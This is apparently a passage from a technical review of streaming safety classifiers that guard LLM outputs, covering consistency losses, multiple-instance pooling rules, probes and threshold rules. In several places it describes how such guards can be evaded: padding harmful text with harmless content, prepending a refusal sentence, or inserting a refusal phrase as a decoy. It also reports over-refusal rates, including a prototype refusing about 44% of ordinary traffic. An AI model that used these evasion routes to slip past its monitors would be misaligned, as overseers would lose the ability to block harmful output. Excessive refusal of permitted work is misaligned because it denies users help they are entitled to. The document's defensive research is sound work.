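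Conjunctions are among the words SCM-7B focuses on before it stops a response. In one example, a "However" separates a warning about poaching from a step-by-step guide to it. FineHarm never labels such words as harmful, so the guard didn't learn to react to "However" directly from the token labels, but it may have learned to from the whole-response label. Testing this would require repeating the analysis on a model trained without L_logic.

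### Kelp and scores that never fall

SCM depends on token labels, but Li, Wu and colleagues trained Kelp with only whole-response labels. To make up for the missing token labels, they assumed that a response starts out safe, may become unsafe, and then stays unsafe. If a guard's scores followed this pattern and never fell, the last score would always be the highest. The any-token verdict and the last-token verdict would then be the same for every response.

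Their Anchored Temporal Consistency (ATC) loss pushes the scores towards this shape:

L = L_ce + λ_tv·L_tv + λ_mono·L_mono

The first term trains the first ten token scores towards "safe", whatever the response's label, and the last ten towards that label. The second term, total variation, is the average size of the change from one token's score to the next, so it discourages scores that jump up and down. The third, monotonicity, is meant to penalize decreases in the score.

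The monotonicity formula in the paper seems to do the opposite. It is

L_mono = mean( ReLU(Ŷ_{t+1} − Ŷ_t) ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If Ŷ is the harm score, a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 costs 0.5 and a fall from 0.7 to 0.2 costs nothing. Penalizing falls would require ReLU(Ŷ_t − Ŷ_{t+1}). The printed version would be correct if Ŷ were the score for "safe", but the paper defines Ŷ as the outputs for all classes and doesn't single one out.

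The sign makes little difference once the anchors have fixed the first and last scores. In any sequence, the total of the rises minus the total of the falls equals the last score minus the first. For example, the scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 have rises totaling 1.3 and falls totaling 0.5, and the difference is 0.8. With the ends fixed, penalizing rises therefore favors the same paths as penalizing falls. The printed version only pulls the ends slightly closer together, which works against the anchors when the response is harmful. Total variation is the sum of the rises and the falls, so it also favors paths without falls, and the third term may add little to the second.

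On a safe response, the scores should be low at both ends, so the ATC loss is lowest when they stay flat in between. It penalizes an isolated spike twice, once for the rise and once for the fall. Discouraging these spikes is probably the loss's most useful effect, because a single spike is enough to stop a response. On a harmful response, the scores have to rise somewhere, but the loss penalizes a jump at token 15 as much as a jump at token 400, so it doesn't locate the onset of harm. The guard has to learn that from differences between the safe and harmful responses in its training data.

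Li, Wu and colleagues tested the loss with two designs for the part of the guard that produces the scores. The simple head is a small network that scores each token from one internal activation vector of the protected model. The new head also carries a running memory from token to token, with learned gates that decide how much of it to keep and how much to overwrite. These are the F1 scores:

| Head and loss | WildGuard, last token | WildGuard, any token | S-Eval, any token | MMSafetyBench, any token | FigStep, any token |
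|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple head | 0.241 | 0.498 | 0.784 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| Simple head + ATC | 0.667 | 0.412 | 0.853 | 0.749 | 0.751 |
| New head | 0.843 | 0.509 | 0.901 | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| New head + ATC (Kelp) | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.802 | 0.803 |

On WildGuard prompts, the ATC loss lowered the simple head's any-token F1 from 0.498 to 0.412 but raised the new head's from 0.509 to 0.833. Li, Wu and colleagues say that the new head and the loss correct different weaknesses. A plausible reason for the drop is that the simple head has no memory of its own, which makes it hard to keep the score high after the harmful passage ends, as the loss requires. On the other three datasets, the loss helped both heads, though sometimes only slightly.

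Applying the F1 arithmetic used for ShieldHead to the WildGuard results gives a rough count of contradictions. With the new head alone, at least about 320 of the 1,725 test responses had a flagged token but a safe final verdict. With the ATC loss added, at most about 190 did, even if the any-token rule caught all 284 unsafe responses. The loss therefore removed well over a hundred contradictions. Last-token F1 hardly changed, so the improvement came from the flags on earlier tokens, mostly through fewer false alarms. This reduction is the most direct evidence for training the two verdicts to agree. The head matters too, since the simple head trained with the ATC loss still produced at least 260 contradictions.

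The opening anchor is safe only if harm rarely starts at once. To check this, Li, Wu and colleagues asked the language model Kimi-K2 to find the first harmful word in each response, and it was among the first ten words in only 1.25% of cases. But Lenin and colleagues say that in typical training data, nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token, which lets a guard score well by judging the prompt alone. The two groups probably define the start of harm differently. For example, a response that opens with "Sure, here's how" has already begun to comply, though none of those words is harmful.

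Longer anchors rely on a stronger assumption, which can hurt performance. On S-Eval, F1 rose as the anchors grew from one token to six and fell when they became too long. Li, Wu and colleagues suspect that long anchors suppress informative spikes and spread labelling errors over more tokens. The assumption that scores shouldn't fall suits prefix scores but not content scores, which drop when the harmful material ends, or forecasts, which should drop whenever a worrying start turns into a refusal.

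Kelp's results also bear on whether token labels are necessary. Trained on FineHarm without them, Kelp reached a macro F1 of 97.57 under the any-token rule, against SCM-7B's published 97.45. The difference is too small to show that Kelp is better, and Li, Wu and colleagues took SCM's figures from its paper because they couldn't fully reproduce the method. But Kelp matched SCM with labels that take much less work to produce, and under a stricter rule that stops at a single flagged token.

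### Agreement built into the labels

Yu and colleagues try to get consistent verdicts without a penalty for contradictions. Their guard, SentGuard, is a language model that reads a prompt with all or part of a response and writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by brief evidence. Its "coarse-to-fine" objective is

L = L_full + λ·L_sent,

with λ set to 4. L_full is the usual training loss on complete responses, and L_sent is the same loss on prefixes that end at sentence boundaries. Yu and colleagues describe λ as balancing "global consistency against sentence sharpness", but neither term compares one verdict with another. A contradiction costs nothing in itself. The guard pays only for departing from the labels.

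The agreement is built into those labels. For each unsafe response, an annotation identifies the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. The training set includes up to two prefixes that end before that sentence, labelled safe. It also includes up to three prefixes that end just after it, plus the full response, all labelled unsafe. A safe response supplies one early prefix and the full text, both labelled safe. During quality control, Yu and colleagues also checked that no response had an unsafe prefix followed by a longer safe one, unless the earlier label was a mistake. A guard that learned these labels perfectly would never flag a prefix and then clear the finished response.

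SentGuard seems to come fairly close. On XSTest it flagged 17 of the 368 safe responses (4.62%) at some prefix, so it can't have flagged and then cleared more than 17. LlamaGuard3-8B did so at least 40 times on the same responses. SentGuard also caught unsafe responses earlier when Yu and colleagues added prefixes to its training data. The share it caught within two sentences rose from 61% to 89% on WildGuard's test set and from 67% to 90% on their own StreamSafe test set.

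Yu and colleagues argue that this is more than a shift in threshold, since the gains persist at later sentences. But a lower threshold would also catch more responses at later sentences, and they don't give the false-alarm rate of the version trained only on full responses. They report results from a single training run, though their tests with four base models offer some reassurance, since the F1 scores on full StreamSafe responses all fall between 98.6% and 98.9%.

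Labels of this kind improve on SCM's logic term because they discourage contradictions in both directions and mark roughly where the verdict should change. But annotators have to identify the first harmful sentence, which is the work that linking the verdicts without extra labels was supposed to avoid. When the harm is spread across a response, they still have to pick a sentence at which it becomes unsafe, even if no single sentence makes it so.

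### Agreement between reasoning and verdict

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the two can conflict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a harmful intent in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and guards that answer "unsafe" after reasoning that gives no grounds for it. The paper is relevant here because it also trains two outputs of one model to agree, and because it measures agreement and accuracy separately, although neither output is a judgment on a span of the response.

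In the first, text-based stage of their method, a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the safety policy, an example and the correct verdict, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict. A judge then scores whether the reasoning applies the policy properly and whether the verdict follows from it. Wang and colleagues discard low-scoring examples and train the guard on the rest.

The second stage works on the guard's internal activations. Wang and colleagues trace which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, matter most for writing the reasoning and which matter most for the verdict. They add up the average activations of each group to get two vectors, v_R and v_Y, and compute reference versions, v_R* and v_Y*, from examples with highly consistent reasoning. The extra loss is

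‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η·‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖².

The first two terms keep each vector near its reference, and the third preserves the relation between the vectors. Another term keeps the guard's outputs close to those of the first-stage model.

For the 7-billion-parameter guard, the second stage raised the judge's consistency score on responses from 9.09 to 9.41 out of 10, and average F1 from 80.78 to 81.65. Accuracy improved along with consistency, but only slightly.

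Wang and colleagues also report results with their second stage replaced by direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer good outputs over bad ones. The DPO guard's verdicts matched its reasoning better, but it was slightly worse at recognizing harm. On responses, its consistency score was higher (9.71 against 9.42) and its F1 was lower (80.88 against 81.65). On prompts, consistency was 9.65 against 9.36, and F1 was 80.69 against 81.58.

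## The case for computing the whole verdict from the parts

Training two verdicts to agree makes contradictions rarer but doesn't rule them out. Kelp's any-token and last-token F1 scores still differ slightly after training with the consistency loss, so its verdicts must still conflict on some responses. The alternative is to have the guard score only the parts and use a fixed rule to compute the whole-response score from those scores, so there is no separately predicted verdict that could conflict with them. If the rule takes the maximum and both levels share a threshold, the guard flags a response exactly when it flags at least one part. This holds for every response, including those unlike the training data.

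A reviewer can also trace every flag to the part that caused it. And harmless padding can't hide a harmful part, because adding low scores to a list never lowers its maximum. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, mention "good word" attacks on antivirus software, where an attacker adds innocent content to a malicious file until the detector lets it through. A chatbot user could try this by asking for instructions wrapped in several paragraphs of safety advice, and it might well work against a guard that averages its scores.

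### Bags and instances

The idea comes from multiple-instance learning (MIL), which trains a model on labels for groups of items ("bags") when the individual items ("instances") are unlabelled. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with a locksmith who wants to work out what shape of key opens a supply room. The staff hand over entire key chains, and the locksmith knows only that each chain holds a key that works.

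In their formulation, a function g judges single instances, and the label f of a bag follows from it:

f(bag) = 1 if g(instance) = 1 for at least one instance in the bag, and 0 otherwise.

The standard assumption in multiple-instance learning (MIL) is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. It was motivated by drug design, where a molecule can twist into many shapes but a laboratory measures only whether the molecule binds to its target. A positive result means that at least one shape fits, and a negative result means that none does. In predicting which molecules smell of musk, the best algorithm tried to identify the responsible shapes and was right 89% of the time, while algorithms that ignored the ambiguity about which shapes were responsible did very poorly. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) applied the same assumption to images, learning a simple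 description of a person from pictures that contained that person.

For a guard, the response is the bag and its tokens or sentences are the instances. Under the assumption, a "safe" label means that every token is safe, while an "unsafe" label means only that at least one token is harmful. A guard can learn to score tokens without anyone marking the harmful ones if the assumption holds for responses, though the three bland sentences about locks and empty flats suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

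### What each pooling rule does

A rule that combines the scores is called a pooling function, and the maximum is only one option. Suppose a guard scores the five sentences of a response 0.05, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.05. Below, y_i is the score of part i, n is the number of parts, y is the score of the whole, and w_i is the weight that the guard learns to assign to part i.

| Rule | Formula for y | Result | Parts that receive gradient |
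|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max y_i | 0.60 | Only the highest-scoring part |
| Mean | Σ y_i / n | 0.18 | All parts equally |
| Noisy-or | 1 − Π(1 − y_i) | 0.71 | All parts, high scores more |
| Linear softmax | Σ y_i² / Σ y_i | 0.43 | All parts, but those below y/2 in the opposite direction |
| Exponential softmax | Σ y_i·exp(y_i) / Σ exp(y_i) | 0.23 | All parts, high scores more |
| Attention | Σ w_i·y_i / Σ w_i | 0.05 to 0.60, depending on the weights | All parts in proportion to their weights, and the weights themselves |

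With a threshold of 0.5, the third sentence is flagged. The maximum and noisy-or also flag the response, while the mean and both softmax rules clear it. So computing the whole verdict from the parts doesn't by itself prevent contradictions. Under the standard assumption, only the maximum with a shared threshold guarantees agreement.

The last column matters because the gradient determines what a guard learns about the parts from a label on the whole. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes the general pattern: each part receives gradient in proportion to the responsibility the rule assigns it. Suppose the response above is labeled unsafe. The maximum, as in SCM's logic term, raises only the highest score, so if the fourth sentence is also harmful, the guard gets no correction for missing it. The mean raises all five scores, including those of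 harmless sentences. Under linear softmax, the derivative of y with respect to y_i is (2y_i − y) / Σ y_j, which is positive only when y_i is above y/2, or about 0.21 here. Training then raises the third score and lowers the other four.

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, tested five of these rules on recordings of traffic and warning sounds. They trained networks on about 50,000 ten-second clips, labelled only with the kinds of sound in each, and checked whether the networks could identify which seconds contained each sound.

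| Rule | F1, whole clips | Precision, seconds | Recall, seconds | F1, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 |

The errors are what we would expect from the gradients. Taking the maximum misses most of the seconds in which a sound occurs, and taking the mean produces many false alarms. The mean still scores best on whole clips, so accurate verdicts on the whole don't show that the verdicts on the parts are accurate.

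One clip contained speech and bicycle noise but no bus. All five networks correctly labeled the whole clip as having no bus, but three of them (mean, exponential softmax and attention) scored some moments above the threshold for "bus". In a guard, the span-level and whole-response judgments would then contradict each other. Wang, Li and Metze report that such false alarms were common throughout the data.

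Attention pooling can give a clip a low whole score while one moment's score stays high. When a clip is labeled "no bus", training can lower the whole score y either by lowering the high-scoring moment's score y_i or by shifting weight w_i away from that moment. The derivative of y with respect to w_i is (y_i − y) / Σ w_j, so on a negative clip training reduces the weight of any moment that scores above the weighted average y. Once that weight is small enough, the whole score is low and training no longer pushes the moment's score down.

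In this test, the maximum, which guarantees agreement, came last at labelling both whole clips and individual seconds. The gap narrowed with more data. After training on about two million clips, the maximum almost matched the other rules on whole clips, and its F1 on seconds rose to 42.2, against 45.4 for linear softmax. These results may overstate how well all the rules would work on text, though, because a harmful sentence often depends on what came before it, whereas a bus is audible within a single second.

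### Length and the noisy-or

Noisy-or looks like the most principled rule. If each y_i is the probability that part i is harmful, and the parts are independent, then 1 − Π(1 − y_i) is exactly the probability that at least one of them is. But it breaks down on long responses. A harmless answer of 200 tokens, each with a score of 0.01, gets

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

The guard gives every token a 99% probability of being fine and still flags the response. At a threshold of 0.5, it would do so after 69 tokens. Here the guard judges the whole positive although no part comes near the threshold, which is the opposite of the contradiction in the bus clip.

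Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, found the same effect in speech recognition. They trained a network on labels that listed which speech sounds occurred in each recording but not when. With the maximum, the network got about 41% of the sounds wrong, which is respectable for labels with so little information (a standard system also trained on the order of the sounds got 15% wrong). With noisy-or, the error rate was above 91%, and the output was mostly blank. The network gave one sound that did occur a score of about 0.02 at each of 130 time steps. Noisy-or combined these scores into 0.93, so close to the correct value of 1 that training put little pressure on the network to raise any of them.

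Noisy-or also penalizes false alarms too heavily, because neighbouring steps aren't independent. A single mistake usually covers several steps in a row, and the formula counts each one as independent evidence. In one example, the loss for a false alarm lasting seven steps was about 15.5 with the maximum and would have been at least 48 with noisy-or. The network learned to keep all its scores low. Token scores in a guard aren't independent either, so guards are likely to have the same two problems.

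On traffic sounds, noisy-or labelled whole clips about as well as the maximum (F1 of 49.6 and 50.1), but its scores for individual moments were so low that they would almost never have crossed a threshold.

### A guard that pools tokens with attention

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, built a MIL guard for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Most guards for these models judge the user's input, and Li and Zhan argue that this makes them refuse too much, because the model often answers a risky request with a refusal or a warning. Their guard, OutGuard, judges the output. It treats a response as a bag and its tokens as instances, with each token represented by a vector h_i of the protected model's internal activations. A small network gives every token a weight:

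a_i = exp( wᵀ[ tanh(V·h_i) ⊙ σ(U·h_i) ] ) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens).

Here w, V and U are learned, ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is the gated attention that *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) proposed for tasks such as finding cancer in tissue images. Ilse and colleagues added the gate, which is the σ part, because tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, and this limits what the weights can express. OutGuard adds up the weighted vectors, z = Σ a_i·h_i, and a linear layer turns z into a verdict.

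One extra loss term rewards concentrating the weights on a few tokens, and a second makes the heavily weighted tokens of a response similar to each other and different from the rest. Li and Zhan train a separate classifier on each layer of the protected model, keep those that do well on validation data, and combine their predictions by vote.

OutGuard's stated rule is looser than the standard assumption. It counts a response as harmful when "a sufficient number of instances exhibit harmful semantic signals". Li and Zhan don't say what number is sufficient, and the formula doesn't count tokens. The weights always add up to 1, so the verdict depends on the weighted share of harmful signals, and five harmful tokens could decide the verdict in one response but make no difference in another. The loss term that concentrates the weights pushes the model towards the standard assumption, since it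 is smallest when a single token has all the weight.

Li and Zhan tested OutGuard on two multimodal models. Five language models voted on whether each output was harmful.

| Test data | Protected model | F1 | Failure to block | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | LLaVA 1.6 | 0.934 | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Same sources as training | Qwen 3.5 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| New sources | LLaVA 1.6 | 0.895 | 2.1% | 20.8% |
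| New sources | Qwen 3.5 | 0.874 | 2.6% | 25.6% |

The strongest rival was an existing detector, LoD, which Li and Zhan retrained on OutGuard's data and labels. Its F1 was 0.894 and 0.938 on familiar sources and 0.814 and 0.819 on new ones. OutGuard's lead is larger on the new sources, even though its over-refusal roughly triples or quadruples there. On XSTest's harmless but alarming questions, OutGuard's over-refusal was still 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen, compared with 71% and 78% for the best rivals.

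The design is also fragile. When Li and Zhan removed the gate or either of the extra loss terms, no layer's classifier was good enough to keep, and the guard stopped working.

### Why attention weights aren't span verdicts

It is tempting to highlight the tokens with the largest weights and present them as the harmful part. But those weights measure how much a token counts, and they leave out which way it counts. In OutGuard, the last layer is linear and the weights add up to 1, so the score before the final conversion to a probability can be rewritten as

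Σ a_i·s_i, where s_i = u·h_i + b,

with u and b the parameters of that last layer. The weight a_i and the token's own score s_i are separate numbers. In a refusal, "I can't help" might have the largest weight of all because it is the best evidence that the response is safe. Highlighting it would mark the most reassuring words as the most dangerous.

Every response, harmful or not, also has a token with the largest weight. The average weight falls as responses get longer, from 0.05 in a 20-token response to 0.005 in a 200-token one, so no fixed threshold can separate harmful tokens from harmless ones. Ilse and colleagues describe the weights as only a proxy for instance scores, although they hope that the positive instances in a positive bag will get the highest weights.

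A designer could instead use s_i as the span verdict, but that brings back the problem of the bus clip. If a token has a high s_i and a weight near zero, the guard clears a response that contains a flagged token.

### Models that break their own assumption

Raff and Holt found a more basic fault, which also affects the whole verdict. Under the standard assumption, a model may call a bag positive only because of something in it, never because something is missing. They wrote a test for this, modelled on software unit tests.

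The test uses artificial bags of random vectors. Positive bags contain between one and four "positive" vectors among the background noise. During training, every negative bag also contains a decoy, a vector far from all the others and easy to spot. A model can separate the bags by learning to recognize the positive vectors, as the assumption requires, or by learning the shortcut that a bag is positive when the decoy is absent. For the final test, Raff and Holt moved the decoy into the positive bags. A model that follows the assumption won't be affected, but a model that learned the shortcut will label positive bags negative and negative bags positive.

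The metric was AUC, the probability that a random positive bag scores higher than a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5.

| Model | AUC in training | AUC in the test |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of separate instance scores) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling (Ilse and colleagues) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| MI-Net (combines instances before judging) | 1.000 | 0.000 |

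Two other popular designs, based on transformers and graph networks, also fell from 1.000 to 0.000. Another design barely learned the task. Raff and Holt warn that the test can expose a faulty model, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is sound. One older algorithm passed even though its designers had deliberately ignored the MIL assumption.

A refusal is the natural decoy for a guard. If most safe answers to dangerous questions contain "I can't help with that", a guard with attention pooling can learn to label an answer to such a question unsafe when the phrase is missing. To get an unsafe answer past the guard, an attacker would then only need to make the model include the phrase. Raff and Holt didn't test OutGuard, but it uses the same kind of pooling, and neither of its extra loss terms prevents this shortcut.

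Taking the maximum doesn't fully protect a guard from padding either. mi-Net scores each instance in isolation, whereas a token score in a language-model guard depends on all the text before it. Lenin and colleagues report that an attacker could get past an earlier model in their HaloGuard line by putting one refusal sentence before a harmful response. They countered this with training examples that refuse and then comply. When a guard reads from left to right, the maximum guarantees only that padding after the harmful part can't lower the response's score, because padding before it can lower the scores of all the tokens that follow.

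Raff and Holt also define a looser "threshold" version of MIL, in which a bag is positive only if each of several kinds of instance occurs at least a set number of times. OutGuard's "sufficient number" would be the simplest case, with one kind and a minimum above one. They tested models on a rule that required two different kinds together. With the decoy present, mi-Net's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.000, because a maximum over single instances can't represent a requirement that both kinds be present. Attention pooling scored 1.000 on that test but 0.477 on another, which checked whether a model could distinguish bags containing both kinds from bags containing many copies of one. Taking the maximum, the safest rule under the standard assumption, is therefore of little use when harm depends on two kinds of content together, and attention pooling, though more flexible, can't be relied on to learn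 the right combination.

### Pooling over very long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give the most detailed comparison of pooling rules in a working safety system. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Like Kelp, a probe is a small classifier on a model's internal activations, so running it adds almost no computation. The study covers only users' prompts and leaves the monitoring of responses to future work, but pooling raises the same difficulty in both cases because a short harmful passage may sit inside a lot of harmless text.

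They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, made by surrounding a request with code. The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the mean. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a mean above 0. In a 1,000-token prompt, the mean is (1,000 − 900) / 1,000 = +0.1, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same passage, the mean is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses it.

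An attention probe should do better because it can give the harmful passage more weight. But its weights come from a softmax, which never assigns exactly zero. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, the passage gets 94% of the total weight in the short prompt but under 2% in the long one, and the weighted average falls from about +9.4 to −0.8.

MultiMax, one of the new designs, takes the maximum instead. It has several "heads", each with its own way of scoring tokens, and adds up the highest score that each head finds:

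f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j),

where y_j is the processed activation vector of token j and v_h is what head h has learned to look for. However much harmless text surrounds the passage, the highest scores stay where they are. The other new design, the maximum of rolling means, slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest one.

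| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed almost nine in ten of the attacks, which is what dilution would produce. This is the reverse of their claim that softmax attention over-triggers on long inputs. Over-triggering has a plausible mechanism, since a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless token to combine a large weight with a high score.

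The probes that over-triggered relied on a hard maximum. Among 900,000 tokens, even a very rare kind of false alarm will turn up somewhere. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, and a probe trained with attention but read out with MultiMax flagged 44%. The rolling window helps because one odd token can't easily dominate an average of ten, and text outside the window can't dilute that average.

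These percentages depend on the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts. A rule whose scores drift as the text gets longer does badly under that procedure, even if it still ranks attacks above ordinary prompts. This is a fair test for a system that must use one threshold for everything, but a separate threshold for long prompts might have improved the results of some of the weaker probes. Responses are also far shorter than 900,000 tokens, so the rules would probably differ less in a guard that reads outputs.

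MultiMax lacks the plain maximum's guarantee because each head can pick a different token. Suppose one token scores 3 on the first head and −2 on the second, and another token scores −2 and 3. Each token's total is 1, but MultiMax adds the highest score from each head and returns 3 + 3 = 6. With a threshold of 4, the probe flags the text although no single token's total reaches the threshold. This may be an advantage when harm depends on two ingredients in different places.

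### Rules that smooth or hold a verdict

Besides waiting for several flagged tokens, a streaming guard can smooth its scores before taking the maximum. An exponential moving average, which Kramár and colleagues also tested, blends each new score s_j with the running value:

EMA_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·EMA_{j−1}.

With α = 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the five scores from earlier (0.05, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.05) give a highest average of 0.33, so the lone 0.6 no longer crosses a threshold of 0.5. Three scores of 0.6 in a row would raise the average above 0.5. This much smoothing wasn't enough for long prompts, and the probe that used it flagged 13.6% of the ordinary ones.

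HaloGuard 2.0, a streaming guard built by Lenin and colleagues, flags a response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. The first condition can catch a very short harmful answer, such as "Sure. Step 1:", which may produce only one high score. The second catches sustained moderate scores in a response that drifts gradually into harm and may never reach 0.975. If the scores run 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.72, 0.76, 0.20, the 0.80 doesn't trigger the guard because the scores on either side are below 0.70, but the 0.72 and 0.76 trigger it at the fifth token.

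The verdict is also latched, which means it can't change back. The response stays unsafe even though the final score in that sequence is 0.20. Any-token and last-token verdicts can't contradict each other here, because the last score is no longer a separate verdict. The guard's scores still conflict, but the later one doesn't affect the verdict.

With rules like these, the whole verdict agrees with the parts only if a "part" is defined as the unit the rule applies to. For HaloGuard, that is either one token at 0.975 or a pair of tokens at 0.70. A display that highlighted every token above 0.70 would sometimes highlight text in a response that the guard had cleared.

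Lenin and colleagues trained the guard on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so for longer responses they score one stretch from the start and another from the end, taking the higher score where the two overlap. If they scored only one end, an attacker could hide instructions at the other.

Lenin and colleagues searched a grid for the pair of thresholds with the best average F1 on their six benchmarks, considering only rules that could fire on a response of one to three tokens. Choosing thresholds on the test data makes the result look better than it is. To estimate by how much, they picked the rule on half of each benchmark and scored it on the other half, and average F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. Tuning the thresholds separately for each benchmark would have added about three points, but they decided against it because there is no way to tell in live use which benchmark a request resembles.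 Their multilingual guard uses a different rule, which requires three consecutive scores of at least 0.675 and so can never flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

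## The case for deriving token labels from the whole-response label

When a guard pools its token scores, the training loss compares only the combined score with the label, so each response provides one training signal. Researchers can get more signal from the same label by using it to set a target for every token and training each score directly. The token scores and the whole-response verdict then reflect the same judgment about what is harmful, which removes one source of contradictions between them.

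Whole-response labels are also easy to get. Lenin and colleagues trained the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 on PolyGuardMix, a public dataset with over a million labelled responses in 17 languages and no token labels. Language models can also produce such labels. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models voted on each unlabelled text, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. At Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues listed permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and restricted kinds, such as the purification of restricted chemicals. They then had a language model write examples of each, so every example came with a label. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new examples, whereas people would have to recheck hand-marked tokens.

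Supporters add that people agree more about whole responses than about individual tokens, but whole responses can be debatable too. The Qwen team trained strict and lenient versions of a guard model and labeled anything the versions classified differently as "controversial".

The difficulty is that a whole-response label doesn't say where the harm is. In an unsafe response of 500 tokens, the onset could be at any of them, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else. The methods differ in where they get it, and so in what they teach each token. These are the targets they would give to four prefixes of the lock answer, using the invented forecasts from the earlier example:

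| Method | After the refusal | After "That said…" | After the instructions | After the polite ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the label (Sharma and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search for the onset (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast the harm (Kavumba and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Write the text around a known onset (Lenin and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

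### Copying the label to every prefix

For a text of T tokens, the loss that Sharma and colleagues used is

L = λ·L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the guard's prediction after t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −log p_t when y is 1 and −log(1 − p_t) when y is 0. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, included as a regularizer.

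The simplest choice for p_t is the token's own score, s_t. Every position then gets its own correction, and training is stable. But in live use the highest score so far decides what happens, so Sharma and colleagues also used the running, or cumulative, maximum:

p_t = max(s_1, …, s_t).

A guard might score every token of a safe 500-token answer at 0.1 except token 40, which it scores at 0.9. If the loss uses each token's own score, this mistake adds −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 to the loss once. If the loss uses the running maximum, the mistake adds 2.3 at token 40 and at each of the 460 tokens after it, or about 1,060 in total. The larger penalty is closer to the real damage of stopping a safe answer early. On a harmful text, once the guard has given one high score, later low scores add almost nothing to the running-maximum loss.

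The running maximum can make training unstable because, as with other maximum rules, only the highest-scoring token gets a correction. In the example, all 461 corrections from token 40 onwards go to token 40. Once training has lowered that token's score, another token may score highest and receive the corrections instead. Early in training, when the scores mean little, the choice of token is largely random.

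Sharma and colleagues got around this by moving gradually from one choice to the other:

p_t = (1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first every token gets a correction, and by the end the loss matches how the guard works in use.

They report that the running maximum improved performance. Their tests of complete systems suggest that the resulting guard is useful, though the tests don't isolate the effect of the loss. On a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system, 2% of attacks succeeded when a guard checked only the user's input. Adding the output guard lowered this to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later system, with a longer list of harmless content and new thresholds, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

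### Two exchanges with the same opening

Kavumba and colleagues object that copying the label marks words such as "I", "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response. The same problem explains the score of 0.5 in the example from Cunningham and colleagues, where a harmful and a harmless exchange share an opening. If the guard scores the opening p, the two exchanges together cost

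−log p − log(1 − p)

at each token of the opening. The derivative, −1/p + 1/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would be on the verge of flagging an opening in which nothing is wrong.

The running maximum reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a harmful text and a safe text each have 500 tokens and share the first 100, and the guard gives each shared token a score of p. After that, the scores rise to almost 1 in the harmful text and fall in the safe one. The loss is −log p at 100 positions in the harmful text and almost 0 at the rest, but it is −log(1 − p) at all 500 positions in the safe text, because p remains its highest score. The total loss is lowest at p = 100/600 ≈ 0.17.

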